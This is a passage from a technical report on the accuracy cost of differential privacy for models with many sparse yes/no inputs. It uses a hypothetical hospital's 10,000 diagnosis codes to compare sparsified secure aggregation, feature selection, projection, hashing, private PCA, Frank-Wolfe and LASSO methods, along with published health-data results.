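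In a calculation for 100,000 phones that each send a gradient with 8 million coordinates, at an epsilon of 1, the upload fell from 64 megabytes to about 1, and the standard deviation of the noise rose by about 10%. The smaller upload holds roughly one coordinate in 64, so if the positions had been visible, the noise would have been about 8 times as large, even after spreading the gradient evenly. As the upload shrinks further, the error stays nearly flat for a while and then rises sharply, because each sampled block has to be scaled up so much that it stands out.

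### Three servers and the largest entries

*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, November 2025) presents Clover, a protocol that supports top-K sparsification with three servers. A phone moves its K largest values to the front of the vector and creates a permutation, a rule for reordering the entries, that moves them back. It splits the values into random shares and the permutation into three successive shuffles. Two of the shuffles are random, so the phone can describe each with a short seed. For the third, it sends only the K positions needed to place the values. The servers apply the shuffles to the shares in turn. Each server knows only two of the three shuffles, so no single server can work out where the values belong.

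By the papers' formulas, one phone's upload for the hospital's 10,000 counts would be:

| Method | Upload per phone | What servers learn besides totals | Diagnoses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 280 bits | Every diagnosis | None |
| Masked vector | 140,000 bits | Nothing | None |
| SparseSecAgg, 10% target | 23,300 bits | Random positions | About 90% |
| Two servers, blocks of 8 codes | 31,300 bits to each | Nothing | None |
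| Clover, 61-bit numbers | 10,300 bits | Nothing | None |

The methods in the last two rows assume that the servers do not collude. Clover moves much of the traffic from the phones to the servers. In a test with 10 clients per round and a model of 431,080 weights, the clients together uploaded 1.25 megabytes when each sent 0.5% of its entries, while each server exchanged 75 megabytes with the others. For a model with 11 million weights, each server exchanged almost 2 gigabytes. Checks against a cheating server raised that to 5.2 gigabytes and increased the time per round from about 3 minutes to 11.

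*Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) uses no servers and also hides the positions of the selected coordinates with secret permutations. Its protection holds however much computing power an attacker has, but the preparation before aggregation still grows with the total number of coordinates.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, choosing the largest entries instead of random ones greatly improved accuracy. On handwritten digits, with 0.5% of the entries and an epsilon of 6.59, Clover reached about 97% accuracy, similar to training with a trusted server and no sparsification. A method that gave all clients the same random subset reached about 80%. The privacy guarantee was weak, because delta was 0.01 with only 100 clients. None of the datasets had sparse binary inputs.

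Top-K sparsification doesn't raise the sensitivity, because the client doesn't scale up the entries it keeps, and clipping still limits the update's length to C. It doesn't lower the noise either. Clover's servers add noise to every weight, including those no client sent, and the bound on Clover's training error has a noise term proportional to d.

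## Does cutting the number of features help?

DP-SGD adds noise to every weight in a model, so training fewer weights reduces the total noise. If the hospital trains 1,000 weights instead of 10,000, the length of the noise vector falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. But the model then ignores the other 9,000 codes. If the hospital chooses which codes to keep by looking at patients' records, that choice also uses some of the privacy budget.

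### When dropping codes pays

Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, whose 2023 paper on embedding tables came up earlier, derive a condition for when dropping weights should improve accuracy. They start from a standard bound for gradient descent on a convex loss. After T steps, the extra loss is at most

(R/√T) · √((L + α)² + v) + αR,

where R is the diameter of the set of allowed weights, L is the steepest slope of the loss, α is the bias of the gradient estimates and v is the total variance of their noise. Let u be the standard deviation of the noise on each weight's average gradient. Leaving clipping aside, DP-SGD has no bias and a variance of du². If training keeps h weights and drops a fraction γ of the gradient, the bias is γL and the variance is only hu². Dropping gives the smaller bound when

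√(L²(1 + γ)² + hu²) + γL√T < √(L² + du²).

In the hospital's run with 1,000 steps, batches of 1,000 and an epsilon of 1, u is about 0.012. With C = 1, the clipped loss has L = 1, so the right side is 1.56. If the hospital keeps 1,000 codes and loses nothing by dropping the rest, the left side is 1.07, but it rises quickly with γ because of the √T. The two sides are equal at a γ of about 0.015, so dropping 9,000 codes helps only if they account for less than 1.5% of the gradient's length.

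Zhang and Xie's one-step condition is far more lenient. It compares the squared length of the dropped gradient, which here is at most 1, with the squared length of the noise avoided, which is 9,000 × 0.012², or 1.3. Under this condition, the hospital could drop any 9,000 codes, even the most useful ones. The two conditions disagree because noise partly averages out over 1,000 steps, while a dropped code's contribution is missing from every step. The stricter condition compares two worst-case bounds, so dropping codes can help even when that condition isn't met.

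Farokhi (2020), in *Gradient Sparsification Can Improve Performance of Differentially-Private Convex Machine Learning*, analysed keeping only the largest entries of each gradient under pure differential privacy. Dropping the other entries can help when epsilon is small, because noise causes most of the error. It doesn't necessarily help when epsilon is large, because most of the error then comes from the missing entries.

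### Keeping the most common values

Ghazi and colleagues propose two algorithms. The simpler one, DP-FEST, counts how often each value of a feature occurs and adds random noise to the counts. It then keeps the k values with the largest noisy counts and runs DP-SGD on a model that contains only those. If public data, such as word frequencies in published text, show which values are common, the selection uses no privacy budget.

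Otherwise, they set aside an epsilon of 0.01 for the selection and train with the rest. On Criteo's ad data, they divide the 0.01 equally among 26 categorical features, so the noise on each count has a scale of 2,600 ad displays. That is tolerable in a dataset of about 45 million displays, but the hospital's dataset is much smaller. If the hospital used a tenth of its epsilon on noisy code counts, the noise on each would be about 137 patients, and only codes with several hundred patients would reliably be selected. National statistics on diagnoses could provide a similar list without using any epsilon.

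### Choosing again for every batch

A fixed list can't adapt when the common values change from day to day, as they do in advertising. DP-AdaFEST chooses the values to update separately for each batch:

1. For each record, compute the gradient and a contribution map, which has a 1 for every value that the record touches and a 0 elsewhere.
2. Clip each map to a length of C₁, add up the maps, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ₁C₁ to every total.
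3. Set the gradient to zero for every value whose noisy total is below a threshold τ.
4. Clip the remaining gradients to a length of C₂, add them up, and add noise with a standard deviation of σ₂C₂ to the surviving values only.

Adding noise only where the gradient is non-zero would break the privacy guarantee, as explained earlier. This method avoids the problem because it keeps the values whose noisy totals pass the threshold, so the noise can let through a value that nobody has or remove one that somebody has.

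The noisy totals, with noise multiplier σ₁, and the noisy gradient, with noise multiplier σ₂, together use as much privacy budget as a single release with a noise multiplier of (σ₁⁻² + σ₂⁻²)^(−1/2). If σ₁ is five times σ₂, the gradient needs 2% more noise than in ordinary DP-SGD at the same epsilon, compared with 41% more if the two are equal. In the experiments, a σ₁/σ₂ ratio of 5 or 10 gave the best accuracy, because noise in the totals reduces accuracy less than noise in the gradient.

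The hospital would struggle to use this method. For batches of 1,000 and an epsilon of 1, the noise multiplier is 11.8, so a ratio of 5 makes σ₁ about 60. With C₁ = 1, a patient with 20 codes adds 0.22 to each code's total. A code with 2,000 patients appears about 200 times in a batch, so its total is about 45, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise. The selection would be close to random even for the most common codes. Criteo needs a much smaller noise multiplier because its batches of 2,048 are a tiny share of its 45 million displays.

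### Large savings in computing, small gains in accuracy

On the Criteo data, DP-AdaFEST reduced the gradient size (the number of embedding weights that receive an update) by a factor of more than 500,000, while the AUC fell by less than 0.005. Running DP-FEST first and then DP-AdaFEST on the values it kept raised the reduction to a factor of more than a million.

The table sizes in the paper imply about 9.6 million embedding weights, so after a 500,000-fold cut, a typical step updates about 20 of them. A model that barely trains its embedding tables was almost as accurate as one that trains all of them. DP-SGD probably learned little from most of the tables, and most of the accuracy probably came from the numerical features and the dense layers.

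Language models showed smaller savings because their vocabularies are smaller. The table gives the reduction in gradient size for two models' word tables at an epsilon of 1. LoRA freezes a large matrix and trains two thin ones whose product adjusts it.

| Allowed drop in accuracy compared with DP-SGD | DP-AdaFEST, 50,000 words | LoRA, 50,000 words | DP-AdaFEST, 250,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15 times | 6 times | 17 times |
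| 0.005 | 54 times | 24 times | 65 times |
| 0.01 | 54 times | 47 times | 153 times |

With batches of 1,024, accuracy fell sharply when the threshold τ was above 500, especially if the totals had relatively little noise, because the filter also removed useful gradients. An earlier method that chose values by the size of their gradients lost too much accuracy in every configuration.

DP-AdaFEST is also much faster than DP-SGD when there are many values. In a simulation with 10 million values, 100 training steps took 62 seconds with DP-SGD and 0.35 seconds with DP-AdaFEST. With 100,000 values, DP-AdaFEST was only about three times as fast. *LazyDP*, described earlier, achieves a similar speedup without changing the model.

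Filtering features improves accuracy only slightly, far too little to close the gap between private and non-private training. DP-AdaFEST was occasionally more accurate than DP-SGD, but only when it removed few values. On Criteo's full dataset of more than 4 billion displays, ordinary DP-SGD reached an AUC of 0.732 at an epsilon of 1 and 0.736 at a looser epsilon of 8, compared with 0.785 without privacy.

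That dataset covers 24 days, so it also shows how well a fixed list of features works over time. DP-FEST did much worse when it used frequencies from the first day than when it updated them as data arrived. DP-AdaFEST more than doubled the reduction in gradient size at the same accuracy.

### Choosing codes by their link to the outcome

A common code may have nothing to do with readmission. In *Feature Selection from Differentially Private Correlations*, Swope, Khanna and colleagues (2024) instead score each feature by its correlation with the outcome and privately pick the k features with the highest scores. If the hospital records the outcome as 1 for readmitted patients and −1 for the others, a code's score is the number of readmitted patients who have it minus the number of other patients who have it. One patient can change that score by at most 1.

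The older method splits the records into √n blocks, fits a LASSO model to each and keeps the features that most blocks agree on. LASSO is unstable, so the blocks often disagree. Even without privacy noise, the simple correlations found the right features more often in 1,000 runs on synthetic data.

Swope and colleagues then compared private versions on 19 real datasets, mostly of gene activity, with 31 to 248 records and up to 22,283 features. Both methods did badly at an epsilon near 0.1. Correlations did better on many datasets at an epsilon between about 1 and 10, though in the private test on synthetic data they needed an epsilon above 10 to outperform the other method. On one breast cancer dataset, correlations found only about 20% of the top 10 features even at an epsilon of 20. These scores count how many selected features match those chosen by a non-private LASSO, so they don't measure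 the accuracy of a trained model. The method also assumes centred data and doesn't account for the privacy budget that centring would use.

A formula in the paper gives a lower limit on the chance of choosing exactly the right k features. By this formula, the hospital can be 95% certain of choosing its best 20 codes, using its whole epsilon of 1, if the 20th score exceeds the 21st by about 580 patients. The method may work with a smaller gap, but it can't find rare codes, because a code with 10 patients has a score of at most 10, even if all of them were readmitted.

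### Learning the list during training

Zhang and Xie's method runs DP-SGD on all the weights for a short warm-up. It scores each weight by averaging its squared noisy gradients and subtracting the known variance of the noise, then trains only the weights with the highest scores. Computing the scores is post-processing, so it uses no extra privacy budget, but the warm-up leaves less budget for the main training.

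They compared three versions on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with three runs each. Test accuracy was:

| Epsilon | DP-SGD on all weights | Random subset after warm-up | Subset chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.20% | 63.18% | 64.41% |
| 3 | 60.80% | 69.67% | 71.05% |
| 8 | 68.45% | 72.33% | 72.82% |

Training fewer weights improved accuracy by up to 10 points, but a random subset of the weights gave almost nine tenths of that gain. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the subset chosen by score beat DP-SGD by 1.4 points or less. On eye scans for diabetic damage, detection of the minority class collapsed under DP-SGD, and the method restored it.

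A random subset of weights works for image networks because many of the weights can have similar effects. In the hospital's logistic regression, each weight corresponds to one code, so a random subset would miss most of a patient's diagnoses.

The scores wouldn't help with rare codes either. Suppose 60% of the patients with a code are readmitted, compared with half of all patients. If 2,000 patients have the code, its squared average gradient at the start of training is about 0.00008. After 100 warm-up steps with u = 0.012, the error in a score is about 0.00002, which is small enough to detect the code. If only 20 patients have the code, the average gradient is 100 times smaller, so its square is 10,000 times smaller and far below the error.

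### Random projection

Another approach compresses the gradient instead of selecting entries from it. A random projection multiplies the gradient's d entries by a matrix of random numbers to get r < d new entries. A patient's 20 non-zero entries spread over all r new ones, so the gradient is no longer sparse. Its Euclidean norm hardly changes on average, so the noise on each entry stays the same, but fewer entries need noise.

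However, the model still has d weights. To update them, the method multiplies the noisy numbers by the matrix again, which increases the noise. With Gaussian random matrices, the noise then has an expected squared length of du², exactly the same as in DP-SGD. The projection also adds its own random error.

This fits the theory and experiments of Mulrooney, Gupta and colleagues (2025) in *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection*. Their method, DP-GRAPE, has an error bound that grows with √d, as DP-SGD's does. They trained an image model with 85 million weights from scratch and compared DP-GRAPE with DP-Adam, the private version of a widely used optimizer. Averaged over four privacy levels, DP-GRAPE's accuracy was 1.3 points higher on handwritten digits, 2.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points lower on CIFAR-100. When they fine-tuned a language model,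 DP-GRAPE's accuracy was 1 point higher on average.

The main benefit is lower memory use. With a batch size of 40, DP-GRAPE needed 24.4 gigabytes instead of 78.1 to fine-tune the language model. It didn't project the embedding layer, which receives the sparse input.

Mulrooney and colleagues also tested a projection that uses the main directions of the gradient instead of random ones. Those directions depend on private data, so the method had to add noise before finding them. The noise hid the directions, and accuracy was on average 4 to 12 points lower than with DP-Adam, depending on the dataset.

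*Balancing Utility and Privacy* reports that D2P2-SGD, which combines random projection with noise that shrinks to a tenth of its initial level by step 100, was more accurate than the baselines. But it attributes the better accuracy to the shrinking noise, which weakens privacy, and attributes more efficient learning to the projection.

### Feature hashing

Hashing permanently reduces the number of weights, so no later step enlarges the noise. A hash function assigns each of the 10,000 codes to one of, say, 1,000 buckets, and the model has one weight per bucket. The function doesn't depend on the records, so choosing it uses no privacy budget. The noise vector becomes 3.2 times shorter, as it does when the hospital drops 9,000 codes, but every code still affects the predictions.

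The drawback is that about 10 unrelated codes share each weight. If one of them raises the risk of readmission and the others don't, the model learns a weight that mixes their effects. A rare code that shares a bucket with a common one effectively gets the common code's weight. The hospital could instead merge codes by disease group, using a published medical classification, so that codes with the same weight are at least related.

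About 17% of patients with 20 codes would also have two or more in the same bucket. If the hospital records only whether each bucket is occupied, no record has more than 20 ones and the sensitivity doesn't rise. If it records the number of codes in each bucket, a record's L2 norm could be as high as 20 instead of 4.47.

Hashing alone doesn't provide privacy, because anyone who knows the function can hash a guess and look it up. In *Towards Protecting Sensitive Text with Differential Privacy*, Fletcher, Roegiest and Hudek fill every unused position in the hash table with made-up weights, so that an outsider can't tell which words were in the training text. In preliminary experiments, they protected even common words at an epsilon of 0.04 with only a minor loss of accuracy. But they define neighbouring datasets as differing by every occurrence of one word. Applied to the hospital, the guarantee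 would hide whether any patient had a particular code, but not whether a particular patient was in the table.

### Private principal components

Principal component analysis replaces the original features with a few combinations of them that capture most of the variation. A patient's 20 ones become a short list of dense scores, and the model has one weight per score. Because the components are calculated from patients' records, the hospital has to compute them privately.

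One way to find the components privately is to add noise to the table of pair counts, whose main directions are the components. If the table also includes the single counts, each entry gets noise of about 54 patients at an epsilon of 1. By a standard result on random matrices, the noise hides any component whose strength (its eigenvalue) is below about 54 × √10,000, or 5,400. If a group of patients all have the same 20 codes and nobody else has them, the group's component has a strength of 20 times the group's size. The group therefore needs about 270 patients to show up, and finding it would use the hospital's whole privacy budget before training starts.

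Yun and Dudeja (2026), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA*, found the same kind of threshold for a different mechanism, which draws the components at random and favours those that capture more variation. A parameter β controls how strongly it favours them. As β rises, the noise falls and the true components appear one at a time. When the number of features is very large, the private result has no overlap with a component if β is below that component's threshold. Lowering β can then add noise without reducing the privacy loss, and they call the range where this happens a "privacy plateau".

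They applied the mechanism to 200 genetic variants from 2,504 people. Without privacy, the first two components separate people into clusters by ancestry.

| β | Guaranteed epsilon | Ancestry clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | Not visible |
| 0.2 | 3.19 | Not visible |
| 1.2 | 19.17 | Visible |

These epsilons come from a worst-case bound, which could be too pessimistic for a given dataset. Yun and Dudeja therefore calculate how much the output reveals about people in the actual data, and their formulas often closely match simulations. The calculation applies only to that dataset, whereas differential privacy must hold for every possible dataset.

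The results apply when the number of records grows in proportion to the number of features raised to the power 1.5. With far fewer records, an attacker can reliably detect that a person is in the data. For 10,000 features, raising to that power gives a million, which is 100 times the hospital's number of patients. The analysis covers long, dense records, so the requirement may be lower for patients with at most 20 codes.

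### What public data can contribute

Several methods find the main directions of the gradient on public records, which uses no privacy budget, and project the private gradients onto them before adding noise. Unlike random projection, this keeps the noise vector short, because the model moves only along the chosen directions. With 10 directions, the noise would be about 32 times shorter than with 10,000 weights. But 10 directions would cover mainly common codes, and a code missing from the public records wouldn't be covered at all.

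Low-rank updates such as LoRA also start from public data, because they adjust a pretrained model. In experiments by Mulrooney and colleagues on six text tasks, a private version of LoRA trained fewer weights than DP-Adam but was on average 1.8 points less accurate at an epsilon of 2 and 1.4 points less accurate at 6. A low-rank word table still needs a row for every word. Low-rank updates don't reduce the number of weights in the hospital's logistic regression, because those weights form a single column, which already has rank 1.

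Pretraining on public data has produced much larger gains. Bao and Bindschaedler collected these results for private image classifiers:

| Test images | Pretraining | Epsilon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 8 | 81.4–82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 1 | 95.0–96.7% |
| ImageNet | None | 8 | 39.2% |
| ImageNet | JFT-300M, a much larger image collection | 4 | 81.7% |

The methods differ as well as the pretraining, but the pretrained models did better even with stronger privacy.

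The closest evidence for sparse inputs is from Ghazi and colleagues' language experiments. They privately fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model pretrained on public text, to classify film reviews. When they froze its table of 50,265 words and trained only other parts of the model, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points, depending on epsilon. The pretrained table already placed words with similar meanings close together, so private training could improve it only a little.

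The hospital could do something similar if someone published a list of 100 numbers for each diagnosis code, learned from medical text or public records. The hospital could then average the lists for a patient's 20 codes and train 100 weights instead of 10,000, which would make the noise vector 10 times shorter. A code with two patients would benefit from what the model learns about similar, more common codes. The result would depend on how well the public source covers rare diagnoses, and Zhang and Xie warn that suitable public data is often missing for clinical records and rare diseases.

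## How large are the measured losses on wide real data?

Few published measurements come from tables like the hospital's, and some of those have flaws that affect what we can conclude from them. Linear models are the best place to start because each code has one weight and researchers have compared many private methods for fitting these models.

### Methods that change a few weights

DP-SGD releases a noisy value for every weight at every step. Private Frank-Wolfe, which Talwar, Thakurta and Zhang introduced in 2015, releases only one choice per step. The hospital sets a limit λ on the sum of the weights' absolute values, starts with all weights at zero and repeats these steps:

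1. Compute the average gradient over all patients.
2. List the 20,000 most extreme models that the limit allows, each of which puts a weight of λ or −λ on a single code. Score each one by how quickly moving toward it would lower the loss, and add Laplace noise to every score.
3. Move the weights a little way toward the model with the highest noisy score.

The noise does harm only if it changes which code is selected, so the largest noise value matters most. As in greedy coordinate descent, that value grows only with log d, from about 9 times the noise scale with 10,000 codes to about 14 times with a million.

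Frank-Wolfe also suits binary data because its noise depends on the largest entry in a patient's gradient, which is always below 1 for binary records. Having 20 diagnoses rather than one therefore doesn't increase the noise required.

The hospital is still too small to gain much. By a formula in *Scaling Up Differentially Private LASSO Regularized Logistic Regression via Faster Frank-Wolfe Iterations* (Raff, Khanna and Lu, 2023), the noise on the sum of the patients' gradients has a scale of √(8T·ln(1/δ))/ε for T steps. With only 10 steps, the scale is about 30 and the largest noise value is about 280. Suppose the readmission rate is 50% overall but 60% among the 2,000 patients with a certain code. That code's summed gradient is 200 at the start, so noise would often make the algorithm select a different code. If the code's readmission rate were 75%, the sum would be 500 and the algorithm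 would usually select it. For a code with 10 patients, the summed gradient can't exceed 5.

Iterative hard thresholding takes a noisy gradient step on all the weights, keeps the s largest and sets the others to zero. It can therefore keep weights just because their noise is large. If no code had any effect and the hospital kept 20 of its 10,000 weights, noise alone would put all 20 about three standard deviations or more from zero. With 100 steps on the full table, the noise on each summed gradient has a standard deviation of about 37, so a real effect has to reach about 115 to stand out in one step. The code with 60% readmission reaches 89 if each of its patients has 20 diagnoses and C = 1.

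Mangold and colleagues' greedy coordinate descent can also scale the noise to each feature's values, so a feature with values ten times smaller gets a tenth of the noise.

### Sixteen methods on six small datasets

Khanna and colleagues ran about 16 private methods on the same data, with 20 random splits per dataset and epsilons from 0.1 to 5. This table shows the best result at an epsilon of 1, the DP-SGD result, and the best result that any method achieved at an epsilon of 100 and a delta of 0.999, which they used as an approximation to no privacy:

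| Dataset | Records × features | Best private method | DP-SGD | Best "non-private" result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (accuracy) | 270 × 13 | 81.1% | 62.7% | 82.9% |
| DBworld (accuracy) | 64 × 229 | 71.5% | 41.5% | 70.4% |
| RCV1 (accuracy) | 500 × 500 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 64.4% |
| Bodyfat (squared error) | 252 × 14 | 0.031 | 0.092 | 0.011 |
| PAH (squared error) | 80 × 112 | 0.043 | 0.091 | 0.040 |
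| E2006 (squared error) | 500 × 500 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.038 |

Greedy coordinate descent was best on Heart, DBworld, RCV1 and Bodyfat. On PAH and E2006, the best method was a version of hard thresholding that trims extreme gradient values to limit the effect of outliers. Khanna and colleagues conclude that private methods should resist outliers and take each feature's scale into account. But yes/no codes all have the same scale and no outlying values, so the hospital would gain little from either. The winning methods also aren't reliable. On PAH, the greedy method that won on Heart had a squared error of 3.4 at an epsilon of 1 and 429 at an epsilon of 0.1.

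Even the methods with an L1 penalty, which should set many weights to zero, produced models with no zero weights. Accuracy also didn't fall steadily as privacy tightened. The trimmed thresholding method's error on PAH was 0.058 at an epsilon of 0.1, 0.035 at 0.5, 0.065 at 5 and 0.091 in the "non-private" run. Khanna and colleagues suggest that noise may prevent overfitting by acting as regularisation, or that some of the differences are due to chance. If removing the noise makes a method worse, the gap between the private and "non-private" columns doesn't measure the accuracy lost to privacy.

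DP-SGD's low scores in the table are suspicious. Its accuracy on Heart is 62.69% at all five epsilons, although the noise should differ greatly between them. On RCV1, its accuracy at an epsilon of 0.1 is exactly zero in all 20 splits, which looks like a failed run. The model may have barely changed during training, because the learning rate was never above 0.1, training lasted at most 100 iterations, and the data were scaled in a way that made the gradients small.

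The datasets also differ greatly from the hospital's. The most similar is DBworld, which records the words in the subject lines of 64 emails, but a 20% test set holds only about 13 of them. Khanna and colleagues cut RCV1, a collection of news articles, to 500 records and used principal component analysis to replace its sparse word columns with 500 dense scores. They did this to save computing time, because each entry in their results took 12 to 36 hours. Principal component analysis and the centring of each column both use the private records, but the stated epsilon doesn't seem to cover either step.

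### Twenty million features at an epsilon of 0.1

Raff and colleagues made Frank-Wolfe fast enough for the full RCV1 data and much larger tables. Changing a feature's weight affects only the predictions for records that contain that feature, so their program updates only those predictions and the gradients of the features in those records. It also divides the d features into about √d groups and skips whole groups when choosing the next feature, so it doesn't have to check every one. Their version was 10 to about 2,400 times as fast as standard Frank-Wolfe.

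They then trained for 400,000 steps at an epsilon of 0.1. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the share of weights that would stay at zero if every step picked a feature completely at random.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Accuracy | AUC | Weights at zero | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1 | 20,242 | 47,236 | 90.5% | 0.973 | 5.8% | 0.02% |
| News20 | 19,996 | 1,355,191 | 92.4% | 0.987 | 75.2% | 74.4% |
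| URL | 2,396,130 | 3,231,961 | 73.2% | 0.826 | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Web | 350,000 | 16,609,143 | 75.4% | 0.925 | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| KDDA | 8,407,752 | 20,216,830 | 85.3% | 0.533 | 85.3% | 98.0% |

On RCV1, the non-private accuracy is 93.5%, and the best earlier private result at this epsilon was 64.2%. There is good reason to doubt a loss of only three points on 47,236 features, which would be remarkable.

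With 20,242 records, 400,000 steps and a delta of 0.00001, the noise scale is three times the largest possible value of any entry in the average gradient. The most useful word would be at most about 1.2 times as likely to be selected at a given step as a useless one. The selection should therefore be close to random, and the News20 row is consistent with this. But random selection alone can't produce 92% accuracy.

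The explanation seems to be the sign of the gradient. In the algorithm as Raff and colleagues print it, the noisy selection uses only the size of each gradient entry, and the step then reads the entry's sign from the exact gradient to decide whether the weight goes up or down. Suppose only one patient in the hospital has a certain code. If a step picks that code, its weight goes up if the patient was readmitted and down if not. No amount of noise in the selection hides this, so the step breaks the privacy guarantee. The original method avoids the problem by scoring the upward and downward moves separately.

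If the program that produced the table follows the printed algorithm, its true epsilon is much higher than 0.1, and most of the accuracy comes from signs that had no noise added. Each step changes one weight, so at least 98% of KDDA's weights must be zero, and the table's figure of 85.3% is wrong. Until somebody repeats the test with noise on the signs, the 64.2% result, a drop of 29 points, is a safer guide to the loss on RCV1 at this epsilon.

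### Searching for the best set of features

A hospital may care more about which codes matter than about predictions. The exponential mechanism can choose a set of codes privately by drawing it at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the set's prediction error rises. But there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 codes from 10,000, so no computer can score them all.

Prastakos, Behdin and Mazumder (2025), in *Differentially Private High-dimensional Variable Selection via Integer Programming*, use an optimisation solver to find only the R best sets of features. Their method treats every other set as equal to the Rth best, which preserves the privacy guarantee with a delta of zero but makes bad sets somewhat more likely to be chosen. In simulations with 10,000 features, five of which mattered, and an epsilon of 1, it found the right five more often than earlier private methods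 once there were enough records.

Their second method, which did even better, scores sets by how many features they share with the best set. It is private only if the best set beats the second-best by a certain margin. This condition fails whenever the best set contains just one of two codes with identical columns, because swapping them gives an equally good set. The hospital also can't check the margin without looking at private records.

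The simulated features followed a normal distribution. The proofs that both methods find the right set of features require every small group of columns to carry distinct information, and a column of zeros violates this. The hospital's data includes many codes that no patient has, so the proofs don't apply unless the hospital first drops those codes, and it would have to choose them privately too.

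### Too much noise in the objective

Two simple ways to make LASSO private are output perturbation, which fits the model and then adds noise to the weights, and objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term to the loss before fitting. The random term pushes each weight up or down by a random amount, but the penalty can still set weights to zero.

Sakata and Tanzawa (2026), in *Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms*, analysed both for very large tables with a fixed number of records per feature. They don't use epsilon. They measure the average amount by which replacing one record changes the distribution of the published weights. For output perturbation, this leakage is

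E·ρ / (α²σ²),

where E is the prediction error without privacy noise, ρ is the number of non-zero weights divided by the number of features, α is the number of records per feature and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise always reduces the leakage. A stronger penalty also tends to reduce it, because a model with fewer non-zero weights changes less when one record changes.

With objective perturbation, more noise helps only up to a point. The noise makes more weights non-zero, and the model becomes unstable as their number nears the number of records. In the formulas, the ratio of the error on new records to the error on the training records is (α/(α − ρ))². The hospital has one record per feature, so the ratio is about 1.2 with 1,000 non-zero weights and 100 with 9,000. Near that limit, replacing one patient can change the model a lot, so extra noise makes both privacy and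 accuracy worse.

The analysis assumes dense, normally distributed features that all have the same scale. The follow-up paper *Stabilizing Private LASSO under Heterogeneous Covariates via Anisotropic Objective Perturbation* (2026) allows the scales to differ. In its formulas, the squared error in each weight's estimate, before the penalty shrinks it, is inversely proportional to the feature's variance. If the same held for yes/no columns, a code with 10 patients would have 160 times the squared error of a code with 2,000. The leakage measure in these papers is an average, like mutual information, so it can hide a single patient's exposure.

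### Health records, genes and text

The advertising results described earlier are the clearest measurements on wide one-hot inputs, but they protect single ad displays, and the largest dataset has billions of them. Health datasets protect people and are much smaller:

| Data | Records | Features | Epsilon | Protected unit | Private score | Non-private score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1 news text | 20,242 | 47,236, mostly zero | 0.1 | Document | 64.2% accuracy (90.5% from Raff and colleagues) | 93.5% |
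| Clinical text, predicting diagnosis codes | At least 5,586 | Free text | 6 | Probably one document | 0.33 micro-F1 | 0.52 |
| HIV survey in 13 cities | 1,427 | 51, of which 47 are yes/no | 8 | Participant | 0.553 AUC | 0.607 |
| The same HIV survey | 1,427 | 51 | 4 | Participant | 0.524 AUC | 0.607 |
| Heart failure | 299 | 13 | 0.165 | Patient | 0.83 AUC | 0.85 |

None of the health rows has thousands of yes/no inputs. The heart failure result comes from *Privacy-first health research with federated learning* (Sadilek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which reproduced eight health studies and concluded that privacy protection barely reduced accuracy. One of its models is much closer to the hospital's task. It predicts deaths in hospital from diagnosis, medication and procedure codes plus doctors' notes, for about 53,000 admissions, and has 17.5 million weights. The federated version was almost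 as accurate as the centralised one (AUC 0.777 against 0.780), but neither used differential privacy. The private score is for the heart failure model, which uses 13 attributes. With 13 weights, the noise vector is 28 times shorter than with 10,000.

The table in the HIV study by Rahman and colleagues isn't wide, with about 28 participants per feature, while the hospital has one patient per code. The study's results are still relevant to the hospital because its neural network has about 9,857 weights, nearly as many as the hospital's logistic regression, so the same noise per weight gives a noise vector of about the same length. Each city had only about 110 participants for training. A batch of 32 is more than a quarter of such a city, so sampling gives little extra privacy. When Rahman and colleagues calculated epsilon separately for each city, the highest value was between 22 and 224, depending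 on the settings, far above their targets. The AUC at those epsilons was 0.629 to 0.650, which is useful, but epsilons that large give no meaningful privacy guarantee. At an epsilon of 4, the model was barely better than guessing.

*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compared several private methods for assigning codes from ICD-9, an older version of the international disease classification, to clinical text. At an epsilon of 6, the best method reached a micro-F1 of 0.33, or 63% of the non-private score, and two others reached about 0.30 and 0.22. The F1 score combines the share of predicted codes that are correct with the share of true codes that the model finds. The thousands of rare yes/no columns are outputs in this task, but they cause the same problem as rare inputs because each rare code has few examples.

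Models fitted to smaller samples lose accuracy at a higher epsilon. In *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data*, a study of asthma attacks in the UK Biobank, the AUC of the main model began to fall at an epsilon of 0.25 and approached 0.5 below that. In a smaller version that matched each case with one control, the AUC moved away from its baseline at an epsilon of 1.

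*Integrating differential privacy into federated multi-task learning algorithms in dsMTL* trained models on gene-level measurements to study schizophrenia. The non-private AUC was only 0.613, and smaller epsilons lowered it. Larger epsilons left accuracy almost unchanged, but at 2.5 and above, attacks that guess who was in the training data worked as well as they did against the non-private model. The genetic studies in the review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* cover quite different tasks, which include finding patterns in DNA, generating artificial data and making predictions from RNA measurements. RNA measurements aren't yes/no variants. Yun and Dudeja's ancestry analysis did use variants, but only 200 of them. The *LazyDP* results described earlier measure speed, so they don't show how much accuracy a private recommender loses.

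The loss also depends on whether each record or each person is protected. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) trained private models on electrocardiograms, and many patients had several recordings. To protect patients rather than recordings, the researchers kept only each patient's most recent recording. This cut one training set from 475,512 recordings to 146,332 and another from 6.1 million to 1.8 million. An analyst using a table with one row per visit would face a similar choice between protecting only individual visits and losing most of the rows to protect patients.

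### Who loses the most

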